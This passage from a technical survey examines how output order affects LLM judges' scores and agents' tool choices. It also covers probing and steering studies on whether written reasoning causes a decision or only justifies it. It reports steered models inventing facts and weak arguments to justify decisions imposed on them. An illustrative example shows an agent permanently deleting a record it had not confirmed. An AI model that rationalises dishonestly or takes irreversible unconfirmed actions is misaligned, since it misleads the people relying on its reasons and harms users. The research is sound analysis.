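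*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that such averages were more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. The comparisons used pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. Ties explain much of the gain. When GPT-4o scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, without writing reasons, the most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs. On those pairs, the averages matched people's choice 72% of the time.

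They then had the judges write a brief explanation before the score. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs, when the judges scored each answer separately:

| Judge | Most likely score, reasons first | Most likely score, no reasons | Average, reasons first | Average, no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
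| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

When the score was the probability-weighted average of the possible scores, every judge did better without reasons, by 6.5 points on average. GPT-4o gained only 0.6 points from leaving them out, and the three small models gained far more. Wang, Zhang and Choi say this is because the reasons narrow the spread of the probabilities. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's score fell from about 0.8 points without reasons to 0.3 with them. Once the model has written a rationale, it puts nearly all the probability on the matching score, so the average is almost the same as the most likely score.

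By the formula from the first section, a consistent judge's direct probabilities are a weighted sum over all the rationales it might write. Say the judge is equally likely to write a rationale about an answer's clarity, which leads to an 8, or about its missing sources, which leads to a 5. Its direct probabilities cover both scores, with a mean of 6.5. If it gives its reasons first, it writes one of the two rationales and then reports an 8 or a 5 with near certainty. Wang, Zhang and Choi generated only one rationale for each judgment, so they measured only one term of the sum.

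Sampling several rationales and averaging their scores would recover the rest. Wang, Li and colleagues did this in 2023, and GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 56.5% with one explanation to 60.9% with six. Averaging may also explain why putting the analysis first worked well for Chiang and Lee, who averaged 20 samples. This approach requires generating several times as much text.

Reasoning first helped small judges that had to name the better of two answers without scoring them. Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for judging, was right 75.4% of the time on MT-Bench, a second set of pairs, when it reasoned first and 33.4% when it didn't. GPT-4o gained slightly on MT-Bench and lost slightly on RewardBench. This mixed pattern resembles the one for question answering. A small model seems to need written steps to compare two long answers, but not to give one answer a rough score.

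Wang, Zhang and Choi also found that when judges ranked pairs, reasoning made severe position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, more common. This finding seems to contradict Feng and colleagues, whose judges became less consistent without reasons. The two studies may have measured different things, since Feng and colleagues counted every conflict between verdicts equally, however unsure the judge was. If reasoning makes a judge more confident in each verdict, it could produce fewer conflicts overall but more in which the judge is confident in both conflicting verdicts.

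The averaging method needs an API that returns token probabilities, and it complicates writing a rationale. If a judge's average is 6.4 and the rationale comes afterwards, the model has to write it following one particular score, such as 6, so the rationale doesn't reflect the probability on 5 or 7. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest generating several rationales, each after a different score. They tested only one reasoning prompt per setting, with instructions to explain briefly, so their results don't cover the long reasoning of current reasoning models.

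### A judge designed to score first

Some developers put the score first on purpose. In *AutoSec-RAN*, Mishra, Moore and colleagues (2026) built a model that answers questions about attacks on mobile networks, and used Gemma-4-31B to judge the answers. The judge writes four scores between 0 and 1, for faithfulness, correctness, actionability and coverage, and then a short rationale. They had it show no reasoning before the scores so that the rationale could not influence how it calibrates them.

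This reverses the usual argument for putting reasons first. Both sides agree that earlier text affects later scores but disagree about whether this is desirable. Wang, Zhang and Choi's results give some support to putting the score first, at least when the system uses the full set of probabilities. Mishra and colleagues instead read the scores from the written text, so they give up the reasoning without gaining the extra information that would justify doing so.

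They checked the judge's scores by having two Qwen models score the same answers and comparing the rankings. But comparing rankings would not reveal whether all the scores had shifted up or down together. Such a shift matters here because the average overall score was 0.713, just above the 0.70 they had set as the threshold for a useful answer. In the dialogue experiment, GPT-4-0613's scores shifted by more than a fifth of the scale. A far smaller shift in either direction would substantially change this system's margin over the threshold.

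### Reading the verdict from the first token

A judge takes less compute to run if it generates no text. The system gives the model two answers and a question such as "Which is better, X or Y?", then compares the probabilities of "X" and "Y" as the next token. AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used chatbot ranking, computes its main win rate from the probabilities of a single token. When a schema opens with a verdict field that allows only two labels, constrained decoding likewise bases the verdict on the probabilities of those labels.

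Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied what happens when the judge is not about to give a verdict. They tested five open models with up to 8 billion parameters on 620 pairs of answers to technical questions and 419 simpler pairs. They recorded which of the two labels was more likely as the first token. They also let the model write up to 500 tokens, or 1,500 if necessary, and extracted its conclusion.

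Although the prompt asked for exactly one character, the three Qwen3 models would have started with something else on 12% to 49% of the technical pairs, compared with less than 3% for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Just changing the labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised the share of pairs on which Qwen3-8B started with a verdict in both orders from 51% to 68%.

Villuri and colleagues then swapped the two answers and counted how often the preferred answer changed. On the 924 pairs where a judge had not been ready to give a verdict, the preference changed 89.7% of the time when measured by the forced first token and 47.5% of the time when measured by the written conclusion. In 827 of the 829 cases where the forced choice changed, the judge had chosen the answer shown first in both orders.

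Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the two methods in seven of ten combinations of model, test set and labels, and by 6.7 points at most. A large difference in position bias need not change accuracy much. A judge that always picks the first answer is right in exactly one of the two orders, so it scores 50%, and its preference changes on every pair when the order is swapped. A judge that tosses a coin also scores 50% on average, but its preference changes on only half the pairs. On the undecided pairs, the forced token behaved much like the first judge and the written conclusion much like the second, so both were right about half the time.

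The main implication is that reading a judge's verdicts from the first token overstates the position bias it shows when it writes out its answer. The result also shows that written reasoning doesn't make up for a judge's inability to tell which answer is better, since 47.5% is about what chance would give.

Some judges also gave a verdict first and then contradicted it in their written conclusion. This happened in 0% to 5.5% of the pairs where the judge led with a label, depending on the model. Typically, the response opened with X and ended by stating that Y was better. In a verdict-first schema, the software would record X.

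The effect may be smaller in JSON. After a model writes the field name "verdict" and an opening quotation mark, a label is the natural next token, and the model may rarely write anything else. The test also provides little evidence about larger judges. The undecided pairs all came from Qwen3 models with thinking mode switched off. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), which studied models in general rather than judges, found that position bias was usually worse below 32 billion parameters and almost disappeared when models reasoned at length before answering.

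Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often a judge would have started with a verdict. Measuring this takes one pass through the model per prompt and no human labels. They also tested a compromise in which the judge writes out an answer only when its most likely first token isn't a verdict. This avoided 85.5% of the generation but missed the cases where a judge starts with one verdict and concludes with the other.

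### When the schema has several scores

Many LLM judges return several scores, such as accuracy, clarity and overall quality. If the overall score comes first, the model generates the others with that score in its context, which might bring them closer to it. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. For example, a high asking price can raise a buyer's estimate of what a house is worth.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) studied anchoring on scores already in the prompt. Eight models rated 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. Another added that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and a score supposedly from an earlier evaluation. That score was picked at random from values below 4, so it carried no information about the text, but nothing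 in the prompt indicated this.

Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings when they saw the earlier score. The average rating fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which cut the share of texts that passed by 22 and 14 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change. The earlier scores were all low, so the study doesn't test whether a high one would raise ratings. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* provides some evidence that it would, since feedback from a previous judge in the prompt raised scores in every configuration.

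It is not certain that the earlier score itself caused the shift, because the attempt number and the layout changed along with it, and no version had an irrelevant number in the same place. The size of the earlier score mattered in one test but not in another. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave a 5 with 93% probability when shown no earlier score, but almost always gave a 4 when shown one, whether it was 1.0 or 3.9. On one summary, its rating rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, which looks more like true anchoring.

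Kapetanovic and colleagues also used data from a system that checks the content of messaging campaigns. GPT-4.1 re-examined 222 messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly. It gave the right label to 21.6% of them when it hadn't seen the classifier's label, and to 11.3% when it had.

In a test on one summary, telling GPT-4.1 to analyse the text step by step before scoring increased the score drop caused by an anchor from 0.43 points to 0.63. But the prompt also asked for JSON with the score listed before the rationale. If GPT-4.1 put its analysis in the rationale field, the analysis came after the score and couldn't have corrected it. A schema with the rationale first would be a fairer test of whether reasoning before the score protects a judge from an anchor.

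All of this evidence concerns scores given to the judge from outside. An overall score that the judge has just written is different, because it is based on the text being judged and is a reasonable guide to the other scores. Good texts tend to do well on every criterion, so agreement among the scores isn't evidence of anchoring. Swapping the order is a better test. As with verdicts and rationales, a consistent judge's clarity scores have the same average whether they come before or after the overall score. If the average changes, the order is affecting the scores, and comparing them with human ratings could show which order is better.

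In one experiment by Wang, Zhang and Choi, GPT-4o ranked several answers to a question, either directly or after first stating in the same output which answer it preferred in every possible pair, without giving reasons. Stating these preferences first lowered the accuracy of the final ranking from 86.8% to 83.7% on MT-Bench and from 69.9% to 62.4% on RM-Bench. The two prompts differed in other ways, but the result fits the idea that hasty early judgments can make a later one worse. It also counts against always putting the overall verdict after the detailed ones, since detailed scores given without reasoning are still snap judgments.

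Mishra and colleagues avoid part of the problem by never asking their judge for an overall score. Software computes it after the judge has finished, as 0.3 × faithfulness + 0.5 × correctness + 0.2 × actionability, so it can't influence the individual scores. The judge's four scores can still influence each other, since it writes faithfulness before correctness. A separate call for each criterion would prevent that, but the judge would have to read the same text four times.

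## What happens when an agent chooses a tool before giving its reasons?

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and using the results to decide what to do next. If it names a tool before giving its reasons, the reasons can still improve the arguments it passes to the tool, but they can't change which tool it calls. Standard tool calls put the tool's name before all of its arguments, including any argument called "reason". The reasons can affect the choice only if the model writes them before the call, or if the developer makes the choice a field that comes after the reasons.

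### The order of tokens in a tool call

A response with a tool call contains the tool's name and arguments, and may also contain separate reasoning and text for the user. According to OpenAI's undated guide *Function calling*, a streamed response gives the function's name first and then the arguments, piece by piece. Claude's responses have the same order. In a streaming example from Anthropic's *Thinking*, the call opens with the name "edit_file" and an empty input. In OpenAI's format for its open gpt-oss models, quoted in the Hugging Face discussion *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, the model writes its chain of thought, then sometimes a message telling the user which tools it is about to call, and then the call.

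Suppose an agent can call either `delete_record` or `ask_user`. The names start differently, so the first token of the name normally settles the choice. If the tools were instead `delete_record` and `delete_draft`, the choice would stay open until the model had written the shared prefix "delete_".

Let t be the tool, r the reason and a the other arguments. If the reason is the first argument, the model draws the three in this order:

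p(t, r, a | x) = p(t|x) · p(r|x,t) · p(a|x,t,r).

The first factor determines the tool, and r does not appear in it. If the model writes its reasons before the call, the order becomes

p(r, t, a | x) = p(r|x) · p(t|x,r) · p(a|x,r,t),

and the choice of tool now depends on the reasons.

Adding a reason argument could still change which tool the model chooses, because OpenAI places the function definitions in the model's prompt. LLM judges gave different scores when the prompt asked for an explanation after the score, and tool choices might shift in the same way. The cause would be the wording of the schema, since the model has not yet written any reasons when it chooses the tool.

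### Deleting a record or asking the user

For example, a user might ask a customer database assistant to delete Ana Silva's record, and a search might return two people with that name. Record 1041 has an unpaid invoice, and record 2213 has no orders. Deletion is permanent, so the assistant should ask which record the user means.

In the first layout, both tools have a "reason" argument, and the model writes nothing before the call:

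```json
{
  "name": "delete_record",
  "arguments": {
    "reason": "Two records match. 2213 has no orders, so it is probably the one to remove.",
    "record_id": "2213"
  }
}
```

The model commits to a tool when it writes the name on the second line. It then notices the problem, but can only use what it noticed to choose which record to delete. Many APIs allow several calls in one response, so the model could add a call to `ask_user` afterwards, but the deletion would still be in the list of calls for the software to run. If the schema allowed `record_id` to be null, the model could also make the deletion call harmless.

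In the second layout, the model writes text before it opens the call:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "text",
    "text": "Two records match this name, and deletion is permanent."
  },
  {
    "type": "tool_use",
    "name": "ask_user",
    "input": {"question": "Which Ana Silva do you mean, 1041 or 2213?"}
  }
]
```

The agent still commits to a tool when it writes the tool's name, but now it writes its reasons first. A separate thinking step works the same way, except that the reasoning appears in its own block or stays hidden.

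The third layout replaces the two tools with a single schema, and the developer's software runs whichever action the model selects:

```json
{
  "rationale": "Two records match this name, and deletion is permanent.",
  "action": "ask_user",
  "record_id": null,
  "question": "Which Ana Silva do you mean, 1041 or 2213?"
}
```

In this layout, the model makes its choice when it writes the value of "action", and the grammar requires it to write a rationale first. The second layout doesn't guarantee this, because the model may skip the text.

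Some invented numbers show how a reason argument can look more useful than it is. Suppose that in the first layout the model chooses `delete_record` 60% of the time. Without a reason argument, it picks the wrong record in half of those cases, and with one, in a fifth of them. The share of runs in which it deletes the wrong record falls from 30% to 12%, but the model still deletes something in 60% of runs when it should have asked. Now suppose that in the third layout the rationale mentions the second match 75% of the time, after which the model deletes a record in 10% of cases, compared with 80% when the rationale misses it. The model then deletes a record in

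0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 27.5%

of runs. A test that counted only wrongly deleted records would show a large benefit from the reason argument, even though it never changed the choice of tool.

The third layout also works as a tool call. Anthropic's *Define tools* recommends combining related operations, such as creating, reviewing and merging a code change, into one tool with an "action" parameter. Anthropic's aim is to make the right tool easier to select, but combining operations also moves part of the decision from the tool's name to its arguments. If the tool has a required rationale parameter before "action", the model writes its rationale before choosing the action.

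A home-made action schema may be less familiar to the model than ordinary functions, which OpenAI presents in a syntax its models were trained on. Rubrik's name-sorting model did worse when a schema forced it to use an unfamiliar field order, so a developer should compare the two layouts on real cases before switching.

The available tools also matter. If an API setting requires a tool call and `delete_record` is the only tool, the model can't ask a question in any of these layouts, because asking isn't one of the permitted actions.

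### Adding a "think" argument to every function

Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Augmented Function Calling*, tested a version of the first layout. They added a "think" argument to every function, and their software removed it before running the function. For a given function, their formula is

p(think, arguments | x) = p(think | x) · p(arguments | x, think).

The formula describes how reasons can guide the arguments once the model has picked a function, since the function isn't one of the variables.

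They also added reasoning to individual arguments. A scoring rule rates each argument by how much it depends on others, how complex its type is and how strict its validation rules are. If the score passes a threshold, the model writes a reason for that argument before its value. In a database query, for example, the model could explain its choice of table separately from its choice of filters. In the deletion example, it could explain why it chose record 2213, but only after choosing to delete.

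The tests used ToolBench, a benchmark built on more than 16,000 real web APIs. The main measure was the pass rate, the share of tasks the agent completed within ten tool calls. These are the averages over three types of task:

| Model | Standard calls | With "think" arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.7% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 59.2% |
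| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.4% | 60.3% |

All seven models improved by 1.7 to 2.5 points. The standard deviations of these averages over three runs were below one point, so the gains are small but consistent.

Both versions already let the model reason before each action, using a method called ReAct. The experiment therefore measured how much an extra "think" argument added to that reasoning, not the effect of a "think" argument when it is the only reasoning, as in the first layout above. Wei and colleagues also refined the descriptions of the "think" arguments over five rounds, using feedback from validation tasks. Standard calls had no equivalent step, so the tuning may account for part of the gain.

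A second comparison had GPT-4o judge the arguments themselves, with 1,000 cases per model. On average, it preferred the arguments from the "think" version 69.6% of the time and the standard ones 18.2%, with the rest ties. That gap is far larger than the two-point difference in pass rate. Perhaps better arguments don't help much when the agent has chosen the wrong function or the API fails. Or GPT-4o may prefer more elaborate arguments even when they don't change the result. Wei and colleagues don't report how often the agent chose the right function, which would help distinguish these explanations.

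The "think" arguments are described as guiding the choice of function, but they can't do that within a single call if the function's name comes first. The reasons given in one call can stay in the conversation and influence the next choice, although an agent whose first call deletes a record has no earlier reasons to draw on.

The study also never tested the "think" argument at the end of the call, so it can't show whether the argument's position matters. The position could matter in practice because the method registers "think" as optional, and under Anthropic's schema rules Claude would write it after the required arguments it was meant to guide. Marking "think" as required and listing it first would avoid this.

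### Reasoning before the call in training data

Whether an agent reasons usefully before a tool call depends partly on its training examples. *PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this with the image-reading model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was given one tool to zoom in on part of an image and another to run Python code.

The model first learned from worked examples and then went through reinforcement learning, in which it practised on new questions and received a reward only for correct final answers. Hu and colleagues built three sets of 2,000 examples with similar total lengths. Each set included the same 500 examples without tools, and the other 1,500 differed in how many calls they made. The sets with more calls had less reasoning before each one:

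| Training set | Calls per tool-using example | Reasoning tokens before each call | Questions where the final model used a tool | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 623 | 75.0% | 67.7% |
| Medium | 2 or 3 | 302 | 20.8% | 67.7% |
| High | 4 or more | 161 | 5.4% | 66.2% |

The model that had seen the most tool calls in training almost stopped using tools. Hu and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of reinforcement learning. Let I be the share of attempts that use a tool, C the accuracy of those attempts and D the accuracy of the attempts without one. Then I changes at the rate

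dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D).

During reinforcement learning, tool use grows only when attempts with a tool succeed more often than attempts without one. Before this training, having tools available lowered the High model's accuracy from 63.5% to 43.5%, while the Low model lost only 0.3 points. Training was therefore likely to reduce the High model's tool use.

These three sets can't show that the shorter reasoning caused the problem, because the number of calls varied too. Hu and colleagues therefore filtered the High set by the average length of the reasoning before each call. They kept the examples with the longest reasoning, 320 in all including some without tools, and repeated them so that the total amount of training text stayed about the same. They compared this with other ways of selecting a subset of the same size in tokens:

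| Examples kept from the High set | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 66.24% |
| Longest average reasoning before each call | 69.75% |
| Random | 66.67% |
| Random, matched for source, tool, number of calls and length | 68.39% |
| Longest total reasoning | 65.15% |

Much of the gain came from the mix of examples, since the matched random set also did well. The remaining advantage of 1.36 points is modest, given that sampling alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.6 points on a test of 6,431 questions. Selecting examples by their total reasoning did not help. An example can have a lot of reasoning in total just because it makes many calls, each with little explanation.

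In a more direct test, Hu and colleagues started with a larger filtered set of examples and cut the reasoning before each tool call to about half its length, leaving the questions, calls and results unchanged. They trained the model on the shortened examples for twice as many rounds to make up for the missing text, but accuracy still fell from 67.92% to 65.85%. A shortened example might include the step of zooming in on a chart's axis but omit that the units there determine the answer.

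It's less clear whether longer reasoning improved the decision to use a tool at all. Hu and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol assess samples of tool use from the final models:

| What the judge assessed | MathVista, High | MathVista, filtered | WeMath, High | WeMath, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first call was justified | 62.5% | 46.9% | 18.2% | 43.8% |
| The tool and its arguments were suitable | 21.5% | 35.5% | 57.1% | 65.6% |
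| The model used the code's output correctly | 41.9% | 71.3% | 58.5% | 84.2% |

On both sets of maths problems, the filtered model wrote more suitable calls and made better use of the results. Its first call was justified more often on WeMath but less often on MathVista. Most of the percentages for first calls are multiples of 1/32, which would fit samples of 32 runs, so the difference on MathVista may be only five runs.

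For the assistant with two Ana Silvas, training like this might improve its tool calls without making it much better at recognizing when to ask for clarification. The experiment never put the reasoning after the call, so it provides evidence about the amount of reasoning, not its position.

### Where frameworks put the reasons

In ReAct, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model writes a thought, calls a tool, reads the result and writes another thought. Each thought comes before the action it is meant to support.

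Current tool interfaces keep this order but make the reasoning a separate part of the response. Claude reasons in thinking blocks before the call. Several recent models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, can also write a progress update just before a call, saying what they found and what they will do next. Anthropic describes these updates as text for the person watching, not as reasoning, and the model can skip them. An update can affect the choice of tool because it comes before the tool's name, but it is meant to announce the next step rather than weigh alternatives.

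An agent may also need to reason again after each result. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives an example in which Claude calculates a company's revenue and then queries a database for comparison. Without thinking between calls, Claude reasons only at the start, so it chooses the second tool without reasoning about the first result. In the Ana Silva case, likewise, the assistant learns about the second match only from the search result, so reasoning written before the search couldn't have taken it into account. On models with adaptive thinking, Claude decides when and how much to think, and it thinks between calls automatically. Claude Haiku 4.5 doesn't support this mode.

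Other libraries put the reasons inside the tool call. Spring's *Explainable AI Agents* (2025) describes adding reasoning to a tool's arguments in Spring AI, a Java framework, so that developers can record it before the tool runs. They can also inspect the reasons at that point, but the model chose the tool before writing them.

ToolRegistry's *Rationale-Augmented Tool Calling* documents a similar option, inspired by Wei and colleagues' paper, in a Python library. The option adds an argument called `toolcall_reason`, described as "Why you chose this tool and what you expect from it." The model has already written the tool's name by this point, so the past tense "chose" is accurate. The option is off by default in the core library but on in the command that serves tools to other programs.

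*ToolRegistry* (Ding and Stevens, 2026) describes the model giving its reason, in an argument called `toolcall_reason`, before it fills in the other arguments. In the documentation's weather example, however, both the schema and the sample call put "city" before `toolcall_reason`. The model then writes its reason after choosing the tool and the city, so the reason can't improve either choice. It may still help someone debug the agent, provided they remember that the model wrote it last. The argument is also optional, so the model can leave it out.

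### Forced calls and reasoning modes

A reasoning model normally thinks before choosing a tool, but a forced tool call can prevent this. When a developer forces a call on Claude, the API starts the response for the model, so Claude can't write an explanation before the call even if the prompt asks for one. If a model accepts forced calls with adaptive thinking, the response also has no thinking block. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, thinks by default, but a forced call makes it skip thinking without an error.

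Anthropic's newest larger models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and versions 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos) return an error for every forced call. Older models return an error if a request combines a forced call with a manually set thinking budget. Anthropic recommends leaving the choice of tool on automatic and stating in the prompt when Claude should use the tool. On automatic, Claude may still skip thinking if a request looks simple, as "delete Ana Silva's record" could well do.

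OpenAI's guide doesn't specify whether a forced call skips reasoning. It tells developers to send back any reasoning items that come with a call when they return the tool's result, so a developer can check the response for one. One of the guide's examples requires a call and turns reasoning off. Its only function is a weather lookup, so the model can't pick the wrong tool, but the same settings would be riskier if `delete_record` were also available.

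A framework can force tool calls without the developer asking for it, as LangChain's structured output for Claude has done. In a bug report about Pydantic AI, another Python framework, sharon8811 described an agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking between calls. After an update, the agent failed with an error saying that thinking can't be on when the request forces a tool call. Narrative's *Thinking with forced tool choice* explains why the company's API refuses such requests. Some models accept them but stop reasoning without returning an error, and Narrative reports measurably worse answers, though it gives no figures.

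Claude Haiku 5.5 may therefore reason carefully in a developer's tests with automatic tool choice, then choose without reasoning in a product that forces the call. GPT-4o-mini got only 10% of Fan's maths problems right when the call was forced. If a product needs both a guaranteed format and reasoning, the rationale-first action schema is the better option.

### Irreversible actions

Neither Wei and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues swapped the order of reasons and choice in tasks with irreversible actions. Hu and colleagues' tools only zoom in on images and do calculations, so a bad tool call usually leads to little worse than a wrong answer. The closest evidence is Lin and colleagues' action-first result for driving and robot control, but steering a car is very different from deciding whether a request is clear enough to act on.

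A direct test would give one model a set of clear and ambiguous requests, with the same two actions available in the first and third layouts. It should count wrong deletions and unnecessary questions separately, because an agent that always asked would never delete the wrong record but would be of little use. A version with no rationale would measure how much the reasons help in either position. Even a clear result would not show whether the written reasons caused the better choices, since researchers can sometimes predict a model's tool choice from its internal activations before it writes any text.

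A model can't take back a tool's name after writing it, but the software can still refuse to run the call. Ding and Stevens' library lets developers label tools as destructive and includes a rule that asks for permission before running them. The rule depends on the label, so it works however the model reached its decision. But a reviewer who sees only a reason written after the tool's name is likely to read a case for deletion. In the first layout, the model mentions the second Ana Silva in its reason but presents record 2213 as the sensible choice. Also showing the reviewer both search results would make the mistake easier to spot.

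## Do the written reasons cause the decision or justify it?

Written reasons can either cause a decision or justify it. Even a rationale that comes before the verdict may only justify a verdict the model was going to give anyway. This is the most serious objection to putting the reasons first, because if the model has decided before it writes the first word, moving a field changes little besides how the output looks.

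Experiments on models' internal activations support the objection for questions that a model can answer almost immediately. Several recent studies found that harder decisions form while the model writes.

### Predicting the decision before the first word

As a model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it uses to produce the next token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and outputs a probability, for example that the model will call a tool.

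Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained such probes on two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether to call a tool. The When2Call benchmark includes requests where the right response is to ask for missing information, as with the two Ana Silvas. The BFCL benchmark mixes requests that an available tool can handle with requests that it can't.

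They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random case where the model calls a tool than to a random case where it doesn't. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Before the first reasoning token, the best probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. Their predictions matched those of probes at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. Accuracy dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered to almost perfect by the end.

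Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found much the same for yes-or-no questions. They used five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families, none of them a reasoning model. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", so the reasons always came before the answer. The table gives averages over the five models:

| Task | Probe AUROC before the reasoning | Accuracy gained by reasoning |
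|---|---|---|
| Does a sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.996 | 1.2 points |
| Is an action socially acceptable? | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | 0.910 | 9.4 points |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.748 | 9.7 points |

The probes predicted the answer best on the two tasks where reasoning barely improved accuracy. They did much worse on the logic task, where reasoning helped most. Cox and colleagues infer that the models worked out those answers while writing.

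### A good prediction doesn't prove a decision

Before a model writes its first token, its activations depend only on the prompt. A probe at that point can pick up anything in the prompt that predicts the verdict, even if the model has not yet reached a verdict.

Suppose a moderation model receives equal numbers of threatening and harmless messages. In its rationale, it cites a danger for 95% of the threatening messages and 5% of the harmless ones, and it always gives the verdict the rationale supports. A probe that only detects whether a message is threatening would then predict the verdict correctly 95% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.95. Yet the rationale causes every verdict, and swapping in the opposite rationale would reverse the verdict.

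Something like this may have happened on the logic task. Gemma 2 9B gained the most accuracy from reasoning there, 24 points, but its answers were also the most predictable, with an AUROC of 0.878.

One safeguard is to train a second classifier on the words of the prompt and measure how much the activations improve the prediction. Esakkiraja and colleagues' main results don't include this comparison. In many of their no-tool cases, the available tools don't match the request, so a probe could do well by detecting the mismatch.

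Another check is to run the same prompt several times. Randomness enters only when the model starts choosing tokens, so the activations before the first token are the same each time. If the model calls a tool in some runs but not others, those activations can't have fixed the decision. Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, sampled eight responses to each prompt and trained their decision probes only on prompts where the model made the error in all eight or none. This is sensible for building an error detector, but it excludes prompts with mixed results, where written reasons could affect the decision most.

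Even information relevant to a decision may play no part in producing it. Ke and colleagues selected neurons that contributed strongly to the model's computation and used them to detect tool errors. Random sets of neurons, matched for number and layer, worked almost as well. When they altered the neurons that a probe weighted most heavily, the model's behaviour changed no more than in the control runs.

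### Steering the decision

To find out whether an early signal affects the decision, researchers can change it. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations before the reasoning over cases that ended in a tool call, did the same for the other cases, and took the difference between the two averages, v. They then replaced the activations h at one layer with

h + αv,

where a positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool and a negative α pushes it away. This method is called activation steering. At the strongest setting, with 100 test cases for each figure, it changed these shares of decisions:

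| Model and benchmark | From a tool call to none | From no call to a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A push of similar size in a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions.

The reasoning often changed to match the steered decision. In one case, a user said "play baby Shark", and the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, its reasoning identified the same problem but still concluded that it should set the volume to 100.

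Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified how the steered reasoning differed from the original. They agreed on 161 cases in which steering had produced a tool call. In 108 of these, the steered reasoning included made-up facts, argument values or user wishes to support the call. In another 48, it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it with a weak argument. When steering removed a call, only 4 of 88 cases involved invented support, while 61 showed extra hesitation. This difference would make sense if many cases in the first group had no suitable tool, because then only bad reasons could support a call.

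These results show that a model can write a persuasive defence of a decision imposed on it, but not that it normally decides before it reasons. Esakkiraja and colleagues kept pushing the model toward the decision throughout its reasoning, so the push may have changed the reasons, which then changed the decision.

Qwen3-4B's results hint that the written reasoning affects the decision. Without reasoning, the same steering changed only 18% to 29% of the model's decisions, fewer than with reasoning in all four comparisons. If the reasoning only justified a decision already made, including it shouldn't have made the model easier to steer. But a longer output also gives the steering more tokens to act on, so this evidence is only suggestive. A cleaner experiment would steer the model before the first token and then stop.

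Cox and colleagues' steering has a similar limitation, since they applied it at every token after the prompt, including the answer. In most cases, steering along the probe's direction changed far more answers than steering equally strongly in a random orthogonal direction. One steered model called Lionel Messi a basketball player to justify its new answer. Another wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

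In the limes case, the model seems to have reached its answer without relying on the written reasons, but Cox and colleagues acknowledge that steering could have acted directly on the answer token. Strong steering also often damaged the reasoning. In a random sample of 200 steered answers, 108 contained a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow even if that premise was accepted. The same method had almost no effect on gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model they tried.

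### Replacing the reasons

Cox and colleagues also tested the written reasons without changing the activations. They replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis in cases where the models had answered correctly. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. In a second test, they inserted reasoning with a small mistake that pointed to the wrong answer.

The anachronism questions show why both tests are necessary. Removing the reasoning changed between 2% and 14% of the answers, depending on the model, while replacing it with misleading reasoning changed between 52% and 78%. Written reasons were rarely necessary for these answers, but misleading ones often changed them. On questions about social behaviour, misleading reasoning changed only 10% to 38% of the answers.

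A model that leans toward an answer early is not locked into it, because the reasons it writes can still overturn the answer it would have given without them. A bad rationale can therefore lead the model to a wrong verdict when it would otherwise have been right.

### Decisions that form during the reasoning

The clearest evidence against early decisions comes from *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), which gave Qwen3-8B transcripts of group conversations and asked whether an assistant should speak up, for example to correct a mistake, or stay silent. The paper compared its probes with a classifier that used only the words of the prompt, and tested them on conversations of the same type so that the topic couldn't reveal the decision.

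| What the classifier read | AUROC for the decision |
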